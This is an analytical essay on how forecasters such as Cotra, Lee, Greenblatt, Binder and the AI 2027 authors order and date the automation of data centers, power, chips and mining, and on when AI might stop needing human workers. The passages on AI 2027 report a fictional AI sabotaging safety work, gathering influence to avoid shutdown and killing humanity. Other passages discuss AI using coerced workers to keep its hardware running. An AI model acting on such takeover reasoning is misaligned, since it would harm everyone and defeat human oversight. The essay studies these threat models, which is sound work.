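# How AI takeover scenarios and industrial-explosion models order the automation of data centers, power, chips and mining

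## What has to run for AI to do without people

AI systems run on chips in data centers, and people maintain both. Technicians replace failed parts, utility crews keep the electricity flowing, engineers in chip factories make new processors, and miners extract the raw materials. Writers, mostly in 2025 and 2026, have asked when machines could take over this work, in what order, and how far apart the steps would be. Some study AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, and want to know how long those systems would still depend on human workers. Others model economic growth and want to know how fast an economy could expand once factories can build the machines that staff them.

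Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, calls the end point of this process *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems and equipment that could keep making more copies of themselves if every human died. *Infrastructure autonomy* is a stage short of that, in which machines run part or all of the supporting chain without human labor. The chain consists of data-center upkeep, power, chip fabrication, and mining and materials.

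### One chip, from quartz to server

The purest natural quartz known comes from Spruce Pine, a mining district in North Carolina. Most of it goes into crucibles, the pots in which manufacturers melt silicon, rather than into chips. The American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing* estimates that the district supplies roughly 70–90% of the world's crucible quartz. Producers make the silicon itself by heating silicon dioxide with carbon and then refining it chemically. A finished server also contains metals from many other mines. Neel's *The Planetary Factory* lists some of the people who produce them: equipment operators at bauxite mines in Guinea and Australia, workers at aluminum smelters in Yunnan and West Kalimantan, and indebted laborers who dig cobalt by hand near Kolwezi, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

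Crystal growing falls between materials and fabrication. A crystal grower lowers a seed crystal into molten silicon at more than 1,400°C and slowly pulls it upward while it turns, forming a solid cylinder below the seed. Growers use each crucible only once. New growers learn the craft over years of working beside experienced ones.

Saws then cut the cylinder into wafers, which go to a *fab*, a factory that makes computer chips. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, expose it to ultraviolet light in a pattern, etch away the areas the light has weakened and add impurities to the bare silicon to change how it conducts. Other firms slice the wafer into individual chips, seal them in protective packages and ship them through specialized carriers. A single top-end lithography machine, which projects the pattern, has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML, a Dutch company, makes all such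 machines, according to *The Lifecycle of a Semiconductor Chip*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. Clean-room technicians keep the machines within tolerance, and much of what they know isn't in any manual. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee describes thousands of workers in Taiwan who each know that one particular machine needs one particular setting.

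The packaged chip goes into a server, which draws electricity for as long as it runs. Supplying that electricity takes power plant operators, fuel workers, electricians, line crews and the engineers who design substations. These people are in short supply in the United States. Fortune's *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI* (2026) gives an estimate in its title. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* puts the average age of American line workers at 52 and a full apprenticeship at four years, while a large data-center company typically wants its power within 18 months.

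Data centers need fewer people for upkeep than their size suggests. An average facility drawing 2 to 5 megawatts might have 30 permanent staff, according to Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* (2026). Critical environment technicians monitor the power and cooling systems, answer alarms and carry out maintenance, according to Per Scholas' *The Skilled Trades Roles Behind Every Data Center*. Other staff repair the servers, which is constant work in AI clusters. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of one failure every 15 to 18 minutes in clusters of 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. One failed machine can halt a training job spread over thousands of others. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that hardware faults caused 78% of the interruptions it counted on a recurring job with about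 32,000 GPUs.

Wen and colleagues, who work at Google, describe how a repair there is now divided between software and people. Monitoring software takes the faulty machine offline, and stress tests run for many hours. An AI model uses the results to pick the likely faulty part from more than 100 replaceable units and prescribes an action. A technician carries it out, perhaps by unplugging a part and plugging it back in. The tests then run again, and if enough rounds fail, expert technicians take over.

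None of these accounts includes a full headcount for the chain. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people. Lee points out that they cannot all live in one place, because if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines there can't.

### Why the links form a circle

The early stages of chip production also depend on the later ones. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gives the example of aluminum in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), where a smelter needs electricity and machining as well as ore. Mines and smelters need power. Power plants need chips, since electronic controllers run their turbines and switchgear, and solar farms feed the grid through semiconductor devices. These chips are mostly older and simpler than the ones in AI servers, but they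 still come from fabs. Fabs need purified silicon, crucibles, gases and chemicals, and supplying these depends in turn on mining.

Data centers depend on power, chips and mining, but today the other three could mostly operate without AI data centers. As those industries automated, they would depend more on data centers, because the models controlling excavators and repair robots would run on servers. A failure to maintain those servers could then stop a mine.

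The consultancy BRG's report *When the Chips Are Down* describes the semiconductor supply chain as a series of chokepoints and includes human knowledge among the things a country needs to get past them. Hurricane Helene tested one chokepoint, the quartz supply from Spruce Pine, when it caused blackouts and damage in the area in September 2024. TechInsights' *Hurricane Helene and the Great Quartz Shortage Threat* treats the episode as a warning for the entire chip industry. According to the American Ceramic Society, the world's advanced chip production would halt within months if Spruce Pine stopped shipping. How soon depends on stockpiles, for which the society gives no figures.

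A data center that loses grid power can run on backup generators for hours or days. If it loses its supply of spare parts, it shrinks gradually as machines fail. A fab cut off from new crucibles can work until its suppliers' stocks run out. These delays matter for the order of automation because an AI system that controlled only some links in the supply chain would have roughly that long to take over the others, or to find people willing to keep running them.

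### Capability, deployment and closure

"AI can run the power grid" might mean several things, and writers on this topic often slide between them.

*Capability* is whether AI, with suitable robots, could do all the work at a link. The answer usually depends on the last few tasks. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) assigns routine upkeep to robots but still finds possible uses for people in handling failures no one has modeled, ambiguous fluid leaks, damaged robots and new kinds of upgrades. Lee expects the same on the ground, with machines doing 95% to 99% of a job and a person hired for the rest.

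*Deployment* is whether anyone has installed machines to do that work. Cotra describes AI that could build and maintain power plants through robots while humans still do it themselves. If everyone then died, the AI systems might struggle to build enough robots in time to save the grid. Lee's evidence for a slow rollout is Starship, whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed to him ready to spread everywhere when he visited. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still far from everywhere. At Google, software now diagnoses the fault in a repair, but a technician still does the handwork. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that data-center operators trust AI most for lower-risk jobs, such as analyzing sensor data and predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

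A link has *closure* if it can keep going without trade with people. A power station with no staff lacks closure if it buys its replacement turbine blades from a human-run foundry. A system with closure is a *closed supply loop*, which makes everything it needs. Deployment can come well before closure. The toy model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the second part of a series by Binder, begins with an *autonomous sector* (the part of the economy staffed only by machines) that uses goods from the ordinary economy to build itself up.

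The order in which industries are automated depends on the test used, as an invented example shows. Suppose robots can do every job in a mine by 2030 and every repair in a data center by 2032. Data-center owners install them at once because they lose a lot of money when a cluster is idle, while mine owners have cheap workers and wait until 2035. Machines run all the power plants and fabs by 2034. Mining is then automated two years before data-center upkeep if the test is capability, but three years after it if the test is deployment. If the test is closure, both are automated in 2035, because until then people still mine the metal in the data center's spare parts.

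This result does not depend on the invented dates. When suppliers all depend on one another, they all reach closure on the day the slowest one stops needing human workers, apart from any time gained from stockpiles. A writer who puts years between the closure of one link and the next must be assuming large stockpiles, or links that depend on each other less than they do now.

### Two explosions

When machines run the entire production loop, they can use its output to build more power plants, robots and fabs. An *industrial explosion* is growth that speeds up because machines build more and better machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual argument for expecting one, that human labor is the main bottleneck to rapid industrial growth and that output could double every few years or even months if robots replaced it.

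An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems doing AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Ord emphasizes the *generation time*, the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes, and expects very fast progress to end when that time cannot get any shorter. Industry's own feedback loop depends on physical construction, so many scenarios place the intelligence explosion before the industrial one.

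The usual measure of speed is the *doubling time*, the time a stock, such as robots or factories, takes to double. A stock growing continuously at a rate *r* per year doubles every ln 2 / *r* years, so at a rate of 0.7 it doubles about once a year. In a decade, a stock grows 32-fold if it doubles every two years and about 1,000-fold if it doubles every year.

### Scenarios, growth models and how well they back their claims

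Claims about the order of automation come mostly from two kinds of source. One is the *scenario*, a dated story. In *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, a fictional company named OpenBrain builds enormous data centers and trains a model that is especially good at speeding up AI research. Subtracting one date from another gives a *gap length*, the time a source states or implies between one stage of autonomy and the next. But scenario writers have to date every event, even when they have little reason to choose a particular date.

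A *growth model* has stages or equations and often no dates. Forethought, a research organization, divides industrial growth into three stages. Binder's model uses input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other. He explains in *AI Industrial Takeoff*, the first part of his series, that these tables track the full supply chain of every commodity. Using the 2017 tables, he finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The model starts when AI can do human work, and he thinks nobody knows whether that will be in 2030 or 2050. It assumes that every industry is automated at the same time, so although it shows power growing more slowly than most sectors afterwards, it doesn't show which industry would stop needing human workers first.

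These sources support their claims in different ways, so each later section labels the claims it covers as computed, argued or asserted. A *computed* claim follows from data or a model. In an invented example, a factory that makes 1,000 robots a month and needs 4,000 to staff a copy of itself can do so after four months. An *argued* claim comes with reasons, such as the claim that robots will reach data centers before mines because an hour's stoppage costs a data-center owner more. An *asserted* claim is stated without support, such as the claim that machines will run every copper mine by 2036.

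A computed claim can still be wrong. The four-month figure above is right only if the parts for 4,000 robots are on hand and the building for the second factory already exists. Many claims also need more than one label. Binder computes his yearly doubling, but he argues for the premise it depends on, that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

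## Ajeya Cotra's milestones for self-sufficient AI

Cotra set out her definition in *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026) because she thought the usual milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), had become too vague to forecast. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes a panel on which seven or eight people raised their hands when the moderator asked whether AI would be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Most of the panel then predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she questioned them, they backed away from the moderator's definition and said that AGI more or less existed already.

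Cotra's own test, whether AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human died, is harder to weaken. She means "indefinitely" almost literally. The systems would have to find new sources of power and raw materials as the old ones ran out, adapt to heat and pollution from their own factories, and guard against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. She expects they would also train much more capable successors, but leaves this out to keep the definition minimal.

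Cotra chose this test of self-sufficiency partly because of its link to extinction. If AI systems killed everyone before they were self-sufficient, they would shut down too. They might still take control of the world before then, while people kept doing the physical work, willingly or under threat. Cotra therefore opposes delaying safety measures until self-sufficient AI exists.

### Whether her list of work is a forecast

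In Cotra's account, AI systems would first need to keep themselves running by operating robots that maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To add copies, they might at first make their own code more efficient, or train smaller models to imitate larger ones, so that more copies fit on their existing hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, and build data centers and new power sources.

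Cotra is describing what AI systems would do after everyone died, when they would already need to be capable of nearly all of this work. Her list therefore identifies the work involved, but it isn't evidence that machines will take over upkeep first and mining last. Much of its order follows the supply chain between the mine and the server. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she names similar work in a different order, with chip factories first, then repairs, then raw materials. She also doesn't estimate the time between steps in her list.

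Cotra makes a claim about timing for one step, arguing that software gains can come before any physical expansion and eventually run out. Until then, such gains could make up for chips that fail. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of the remaining chips fail each year and none are replaced. Half would be gone after about six and a half years, but if the AI systems had by then halved the computing power each copy needs, they could still run as many copies as at the start. That could give them years to learn chipmaking, provided they could keep the power on.

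### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Later in 2026 Cotra published *Six Milestones for AI Automation* in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It replaces the yes-or-no question with a scale of how much output a sector would lose if all its people left. Farming would lose 100%, as it would have in the year 1000, because tractors and harvesters don't yet run a farm by themselves.

At *adequacy*, removing the people would no longer eliminate all output, so machines could keep going alone, though poorly. At *parity*, removing the machines would start to reduce output more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output. Cotra's example is chess, where a human partner now only hinders a computer.

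The two losses don't have to add up to 100%. Farms might lose well over 90% of their yield without machines, and they would lose all of it without farmers. The definitions do fix the order of the first two thresholds, though. Removing machines can't reduce output by more than 100%, so if removing people would reduce it by less than removing machines would, the loss from removing people is below 100% and the sector is already adequate.

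Cotra applies the scale to two domains. *AI research* is the work of improving AI systems. *AI production* is everything that goes into making and running them, including chips, fabs, equipment makers and power plants. The dates below are her best guesses, except those marked "implied", which are limits that follow from the definitions.

| Threshold | Effect of removing all people | AI research | AI production |
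|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls, but not to zero | By about 2028 | No later than mid-2032 (implied) |
| Parity | Output falls less than it would without the machines | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Output rises | Within a year of parity | After mid-2032 (implied) |

Cotra argues that at research parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of the thousands they have now, and she thinks the resulting speedup would bring research supremacy within another year. She asserts her dates without deriving them from a model.

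Cotra doubts that research has reached adequacy yet. She thinks progress would stop within weeks if AI agents replaced every researcher, but she isn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still advance the field a little over several years. Nobody will know at the time that research has reached adequacy, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it. The same problem applies to power stations and fabs, since no utility would remove its crews to test whether a plant keeps running without them. She expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the stack and it's unclear how replaceable they are.

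Cotra treats AI production as one sector, so her milestones don't specify the order in which the links in its supply chain are automated. They also make adequacy a demanding standard, because the links depend on one another and lasting adequacy in production requires something close to closure in all of them at once.

Even production parity may fall short of self-sufficiency. Suppose, in another invented case, that the stack makes 50 million chips a year while 20 million wear out. Removing all the people cuts output by 70%, to 15 million, so the stock of chips shrinks. If removing the machines would have cut output by 90%, the stack has passed parity but still can't sustain itself. This distinction may explain a gap between Cotra's dates. In her debate with Lee in the magazine Asterisk, she speaks of a 50% chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years, or by about 2036, although her median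 for production parity is mid-2032. Production parity could arrive some years before self-sufficiency, or she may have been rounding.

### How far apart research and production are

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reports Cotra's two parity dates beside his own in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). His median dates are early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for production parity, though he defines the thresholds a little differently. His parity compares firing all the people with going back to the AI of 2020. His production milestone also covers everything needed to win wars, and it allows a brief period for repurposing robots and factories.

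Subtracting the dates gives a gap of about two and a half years for Cotra and more than three and a half for Greenblatt. Greenblatt warns that such subtraction overstates the usual wait. Suppose reaching research parity takes one year with 60% probability and ten years with 40%, and the step from there to production parity has the same odds, independently. The median for each step is one year. But there is only a 36% chance that both go quickly, so the median time to finish both is eleven years. Subtracting the medians gives ten years for a step that will probably take one. The effect is smaller in Greenblatt's own forecasts. His medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at all remote work are about three and a half years apart, but he expects the wait between them to be about 1.75 years if research parity comes before 2035.

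If Cotra's uncertainty has a similar shape, her typical gap between research parity and production parity is shorter than two and a half years. That would fit what she told 80,000 Hours. She expected AI to beat human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s, and thought such systems could run the factories, do the repairs and gather the raw materials within a year, or maybe a couple of years, after that.

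These forecasts are personal judgments and are closely connected. Greenblatt says his view moved a moderate amount in a single week. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* gives "perhaps 2032" for automating the whole production pipeline, but it relies on Cotra and Greenblatt for the research dates, so its agreement with them adds little independent support. In March 2026, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January software forecasts already felt much too conservative. That is a reason to bring the research dates forward, but it has less bearing on how fast anyone can build robots.

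### Making enough robots

Cotra argues that the AI systems coming out of research supremacy would learn new skills from far less data than today's systems need, including the skills of operating robots, mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking. In her view, moving from research to production would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and manufacturing enough *actuators*, the machines through which it can move things. She does not estimate there how many actuators this would take or how fast factories could produce them.

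Figures from Cotra's debate with Lee allow a rough test. They discuss a current output of thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and she thinks an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. If factories built 10,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled their output every year, they would have built just under a million by mid-2032 and about 10 million by the end of 2035. To reach 10 million by mid-2032, output would have to double about every seven months.

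The number needed could be lower, because a robot can work more hours than a person and excavators, robot arms and other non-humanoid machines would do much of the work. Still, on these figures the rollout accounts for a large part of the wait, and Cotra's mid-2032 date is easy to meet only if production more than doubles each year or about a million humanoids is enough.

In the debate, Cotra asks Lee whether yearly doubling could be extrapolated to the number of robots required once everyone agreed that robot bodies matched human ones. He accepts that manufacturing follows fairly predictable learning curves, but he is concerned about repair, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth having. The size of a working fleet depends on how long robots last as much as on how many are made. Factories that make 10 million robots a year can keep 50 million in service if each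 lasts five years, but only about 190,000 if each lasts a week without repair.

The current growth rate of humanoid robot production is a weak guide to future growth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* (2026) points out that doubling is much easier from a few hundred units than from 500,000, and that most buyers today want humanoids for research or marketing. It still counts the trend as some evidence, because humanoid production is growing faster than that of many products at a comparable stage, and manufacturers have hardly begun to automate their production lines.

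Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI better than any expert at remote work could probably also speed up automation by using human physical labor to build its first robots. She expects this whether AI systems have already taken over or people are still in charge, since both would want to automate physical work. A great many people may therefore be working on data centers, power, chips and mining just before machines run them.

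### Why the physical links might fall together

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about the thousands of parts upstream of a chip factory. She said the reward for automating a chip factory is obvious, but the reward for automating an obscure supplier may be much smaller. Cotra's answer was general-purpose robots, which can learn many different physical jobs.

Cotra reasons by analogy with mental work. Single-purpose programs automated arithmetic and chess early. Later, models trained on a very broad range of text learned to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time. She expects physical work to follow a similar course. Factories have used specialized machines for centuries, and self-driving cars are more flexible but can only drive. She thinks that by the time AI can mine, build power plants, maintain robots and deal with surprises, it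 will have to be using robots with general skills. If so, the last jobs in every link of the supply chain would become automatable at about the same time, whatever the order of the earlier ones.

This depends on what holds robots back today. Cotra leans toward their "brains", so she gives weight to the recent move toward training robots by imitation and trial and error. Lee thinks their bodies fall short as well. Picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force, and human hands have dense touch sensors that current robots can't match. Collier brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues, as she understands him, that engineers don't even have the sensors to record the signals that guide human hands. If Brooks is right, the analogy with language models is weakest where Cotra's argument most depends on it, because those models learned from a vast record that people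 had already written. Collier also said that some roboticists reply that self-driving cars make up for their lack of human eyes with lidar and radar, and that engineers might find substitutes for human touch too.

Lee also doubts that a general robot is the cheapest way to automate most jobs. He expects companies to pair a simple, durable machine with a person who brings it parts or fixes it. Each industry would then automate at its own pace, and people would remain in all of them for a long time. He therefore treats sales of humanoids as the warning sign. If robotics progressed rapidly but there were few humanoids, he would infer that people still had an essential role.

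Cotra thinks very capable AI in a data center could become self-sufficient without relying on robots, by directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines. This would skip most of today's industrial chain, so the order in which power, chips and mining are automated would matter much less. She finds it hard to assign this scenario a very low probability. Lee thinks such technology might take decades to develop.

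### The two-year adoption lag

Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once machines can do the work. She calls this an open research problem, so her estimate is tentative.

Her reasons are that the industry sells little directly to consumers, faces light regulation and likes new technology. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. If the remaining capabilities take several more years, she expects earlier AI systems to have spread through the stack by then, so the newest generation would be quick to install. If a supplier is slow to adopt AI, an AI company could buy it or enter the business itself.

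The description suits AI companies and chip designers much better than electric utilities or mines. Entering a supplier's business can also be slow. Google designs its own AI chips, yet Cotra says in the debate that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates chips for much of the industry, is still the bottleneck. She expects this to attract heavy investment, because demand for AI chips is outrunning what TSMC can make. Lee replies that if TSMC is held back by expert knowledge that nobody has written down, robots that take over routine physical tasks won't add much output. Cotra expects AI to learn that knowledge on the job.

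### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Lee's main evidence is the slow spread of machines that already seemed to work. Starship's sidewalk robot is a box on wheels that delivers food at four miles an hour, and Lee doesn't think it needed any major hardware breakthrough to spread. His best guess is that it was held back by the engineering needed to make the robots reliable and easy to fix, the cost of the people who maintain them, and thin profit margins. His second example is Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. Ten years ago, he says, its software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long 99.99% would take. The technology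 now works, but Waymo still needs years to build up its fleet and win regulators' approval.

Thin margins on lunch delivery are a poor guide to the economics of robots in a fab or data center, where an hour of lost output costs far more. Robots inside a fenced plant also avoid many of the approvals that a taxi on public streets needs. The slow progress from 99% to 99.99% reliability is harder to dismiss, since a power plant or chip line needs that reliability at least as much as a taxi does. But these two cases can't show how long that progress will take for robots in general.

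Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the needed abilities to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. Growing from 1,000 robots to 100 million takes about 17 doublings, so on his schedule the number of robots would double every 7 to 14 months, about the pace in Cotra's example. Most of his fifty-year median must be the wait for the prototype. According to Cotra, he had also written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about robot bodies, and about whether clever enough software could make do with poor ones.

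Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. He and Cotra both say they will watch how quickly humanoid robots improve and how many factories make. Lee will also watch their cost and ease of repair, and Cotra would like to see a graph of progress in robotic hands.

These disagreements over details reflect two ways of predicting growth, which Cotra described to 80,000 Hours without claiming to be neutral. People who expect slow change start from more than a century of roughly 2% annual growth, which electricity and computers did not visibly speed up. Those who expect fast change start from ten thousand years of history, over which growth accelerated. Lee's two robots fit the first approach, and Cotra's expectation that AI will build the machines that make more AI fits the second.

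### Counting the people

Cotra would like someone to replace some of this argument, and her own guess of tens of millions of people, with a count. Researchers would map the whole AI production stack, record what people and robots do at each step, and ask how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. They could then track the number of people still needed as it shrank. She suggests starting by asking, for example, how physically automated TSMC and the steps of power production are now.

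Cotra says that the difference between the AI stack needing a million people and needing a thousand is important for studying AI takeover, because once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing defectors or coerced workers could be enough to keep it running. The workers' skills matter too. She asked Lee about an AI population that relied on only a thousand unskilled workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions while robots did the rest. Lee thinks such AI-directed labor could become feasible a decade or more before robots can replace people entirely, but that it would take tens of millions of workers, spread across sites as remote as a mine in Chile.

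Counting these workers requires deciding where the stack ends. Collier found it hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. A lithography technician clearly counts, but a cook in the fab's canteen counts only as long as the fab needs human technicians.

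## The order of events in AI 2027 and AI 2040

Cotra dates AI production as a single sector, while the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has dated events within that sector. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows the fictional company OpenBrain up to a decision in October 2027 and then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AI systems kill almost everyone in mid-2030 and then spread through the solar system. They could do that only if every link had already reached closure.

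### From Agent-5 to takeover

In AI 2027, the company OpenBrain depends on a model named Agent-4 for its research by October 2027, and its staff have found signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. The table gives the main events after that. The gaps between events are calculated with "mid" as June and "late" as November.

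| Date | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | OpenBrain starts using Agent-5, which far surpasses every human at AI research | |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 surpasses human geniuses in every field, and the US and China open special economic zones | 7 months |
| End of 2028 | The zones make a million robots a month | 6 months |
| Late 2029 | Only a few niche industries still sell to the robot economy | 11 months |
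| Mid-2030 | AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons | 7 months |

In the special economic zones, governments waive red tape and AI plans all the work. People who lost their jobs elsewhere come for the high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that these workers wouldn't need to know anything about construction. AI-directed human labor thus comes before robot factories, as it does in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*. The stage is short in this scenario. By late 2029, most people either pretend to do their old jobs or live on a generous basic income, and its one example of the remaining trade is people who collect unused equipment and sell it for scrap.

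Kokotajlo explained this order in the same interview. AI companies are trying to automate their own research before anything else, so he expects most people to be working much as they do today when AI becomes superintelligent. He expects the main limit then to be the lack of hands in the physical world, and whoever controls the AI to want robots, whether to make money, fix roads, compete with China or take over.

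AI 2027 gives reasons for its order of events but not for its dates. It describes its forecast as much better grounded up to 2026, where it mostly extends existing trends in computing power and test scores. It says AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times faster or slower than the scenario describes. The entire industrial build-up happens after October 2027, a period for which AI 2027 compares forecasting to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

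The story allows at most 31 months, from Agent-5 to the killings, for machines to become self-sufficient, and they may do so sooner. Agent-5 could attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, so it gathers influence instead. In 2029 it and its Chinese rival arrange to hand over to a joint successor, Consensus-1, which waits unusually long to attack because it cares so much about succeeding. It attacks once the remaining humans get in the way of its expansion, which could be well after it stopped needing their labor.

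### How trade puts mining and power late

A box on robot economies describes the build-up. Superintelligent AI designs robots that are better and cheaper than today's, and companies convert existing factories to make them. The robots help build more efficient factories and laboratories, which make more and better robots. Some of the new capacity goes to weapons and consumer goods, but most goes into making more capacity.

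While this loop is getting started, the zones buy what they lack from the human economy. In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their three co-authors write that this trade matters most early on, when the robot economy is small and the human economy has plenty to buy or take apart. They estimate that the zones would double in about a year if truly autonomous, and faster with trade.

The robot economy doesn't have to supply its own energy and raw materials until it is as large as the human one. The authors expect its factories to have made huge quantities of mining robots and solar panels by then. It becomes self-sufficient in mining and power late because of the quantities involved, and the authors don't claim that these sectors are harder to automate. As a hypothetical example, a robot economy that used 1% of the world's copper could buy it on the market. If it used as much as everyone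 else combined, the world's mines would have to double their output, and it would do better to mine its own copper.

The box gives no order for energy and raw materials because they share one threshold. That threshold rests on only a rough argument. An economy made up mostly of factories and robots probably uses more metal per dollar of output than one that includes schools and restaurants. If it used ten times as much, it would match human demand for metal at a tenth of the threshold size, more than three doublings earlier. Each input would then have its own threshold, and the robot economy would have to start mining some metals long before it had to build its own power supply, or the other way around.

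AI 2027 answers the worry that raw materials might run out. The scenario concedes that the robot economy would depend on human mines at first, but says that by the time it outgrew those mines, millions of superintelligences would have found new deposits and new ways to exploit them, such as robots that strip-mine the seabed or chemical processes that get more out of raw ore. It asserts this without estimating how long a new mine takes to open. In the story, the robot economy has spread over large parts of the ocean by early 2030, and it then covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels.

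The threshold is hard to reconcile with the dates. If people have little left to sell by late 2029, the robot economy has presumably caught up with the human one by then, 11 months after its output reached a million robots a month. In the scenario, growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which shortens a doubling time of twenty years to seven or eight months. At that rate the robot economy would grow less than threefold in 11 months, so at the end of 2028 it would already have to be more than a third as large as the human economy.

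A million robots a month doesn't imply output that large. If each robot is worth $100,000, a year's production would be worth $1.2 trillion, about 1% of what the world produces. Even if robots were only a tenth of the zones' output, that output would have to double every three or four months to match the human economy by late 2029. So either the zones grow about twice as fast as the notes suggest, or people stop being useful suppliers well before the two economies match.

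### Where the speed comes from

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues chose the pace by looking at how fast economies have changed when governments badly wanted them to, as in World War II, and then guessing that superintelligent managers could do it about five times faster. Neither step uses a model, so the six months from the first zones to a million robots a month is at best an estimate supported by argument.

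His wartime example is the United States, where car factories switched to aircraft and production grew by orders of magnitude. He also mentions Ukraine, which makes several million drones a year, up from what he imagines was only a few hundred at the start of the war. Both are real precedents for conversion, though Ukraine started from a tiny base. The wartime factories also made products that engineers already knew how to build, whereas the zones have to make robots that nobody has built before. That is easier to believe if one already accepts that superintelligence can design the robots quickly.

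The factor of five is extrapolated from differences between human managers. Kokotajlo thinks Elon Musk builds perhaps twice as fast as other leading industrialists, and that a superintelligence should beat Musk by at least the same factor. He rounds the resulting factor of four up to "maybe five times faster". Musk's lead is good evidence that ordinary firms could build faster, but much weaker evidence about how much faster than Musk anyone could build. Some of the delay in any building project also has nothing to do with management. The authors also cite a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Musk built one of the world's largest data centers in about 10% of the usual time. They say they take it with "a massive grain of salt" and would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

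The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked about regulation, lobbying and people's slowness to adopt new technology. Kokotajlo said he expected these to slow things down enormously, which is why the conversion takes as long as a year in the story. He thinks the wartime cases already include such delays, because they show what people managed despite them. He also said the political will would come from fear of losing a war to China and the hope of enormous profits.

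Epoch AI's study of robot production can't be used to test the factor of five, because it assumes that ordinary human engineers and managers run the scale-up throughout. The zones make 12 million robots a year, while the study estimates that factories made roughly 670,000 humanoids, four-legged robots and robot arms in 2025.

AI 2027 supports its estimate of the doubling time with arithmetic about Tesla's factory in Shanghai. It estimates the factory's weight from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same density, the factory's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons, and the factory is probably lighter because a tower needs stronger supports. The factory makes about 750,000 cars a year at two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it makes its own weight in cars in less than five months.

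The time a car factory takes to make its own weight in cars is calculated, though from rough numbers. The step from there to a robot economy that copies itself within a year is argued rather than calculated, and it leaves out the factory's suppliers. A car factory receives finished steel, glass, tires and chips. If the mills, mines and power stations behind it weighed five times as much as the factory, the whole system would take more than two years to make its own weight. Binder's input-output tables include those suppliers, so his yearly doubling supports the one-year figure better than the car factory calculation does.

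They also point to plants and insects, some of which double in weeks, and imagine an algae-like robot economy that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Kokotajlo presents such cases as an upper limit and admits that fast copying may get harder as things get bigger. These cases show that physics allows rapid self-copying, but they don't support any date, because grass grows from sunlight, air and water, while a robot needs refined metals and chips. Growth in the story is also far slower than that of algae.

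### Who makes the chips and mends the servers

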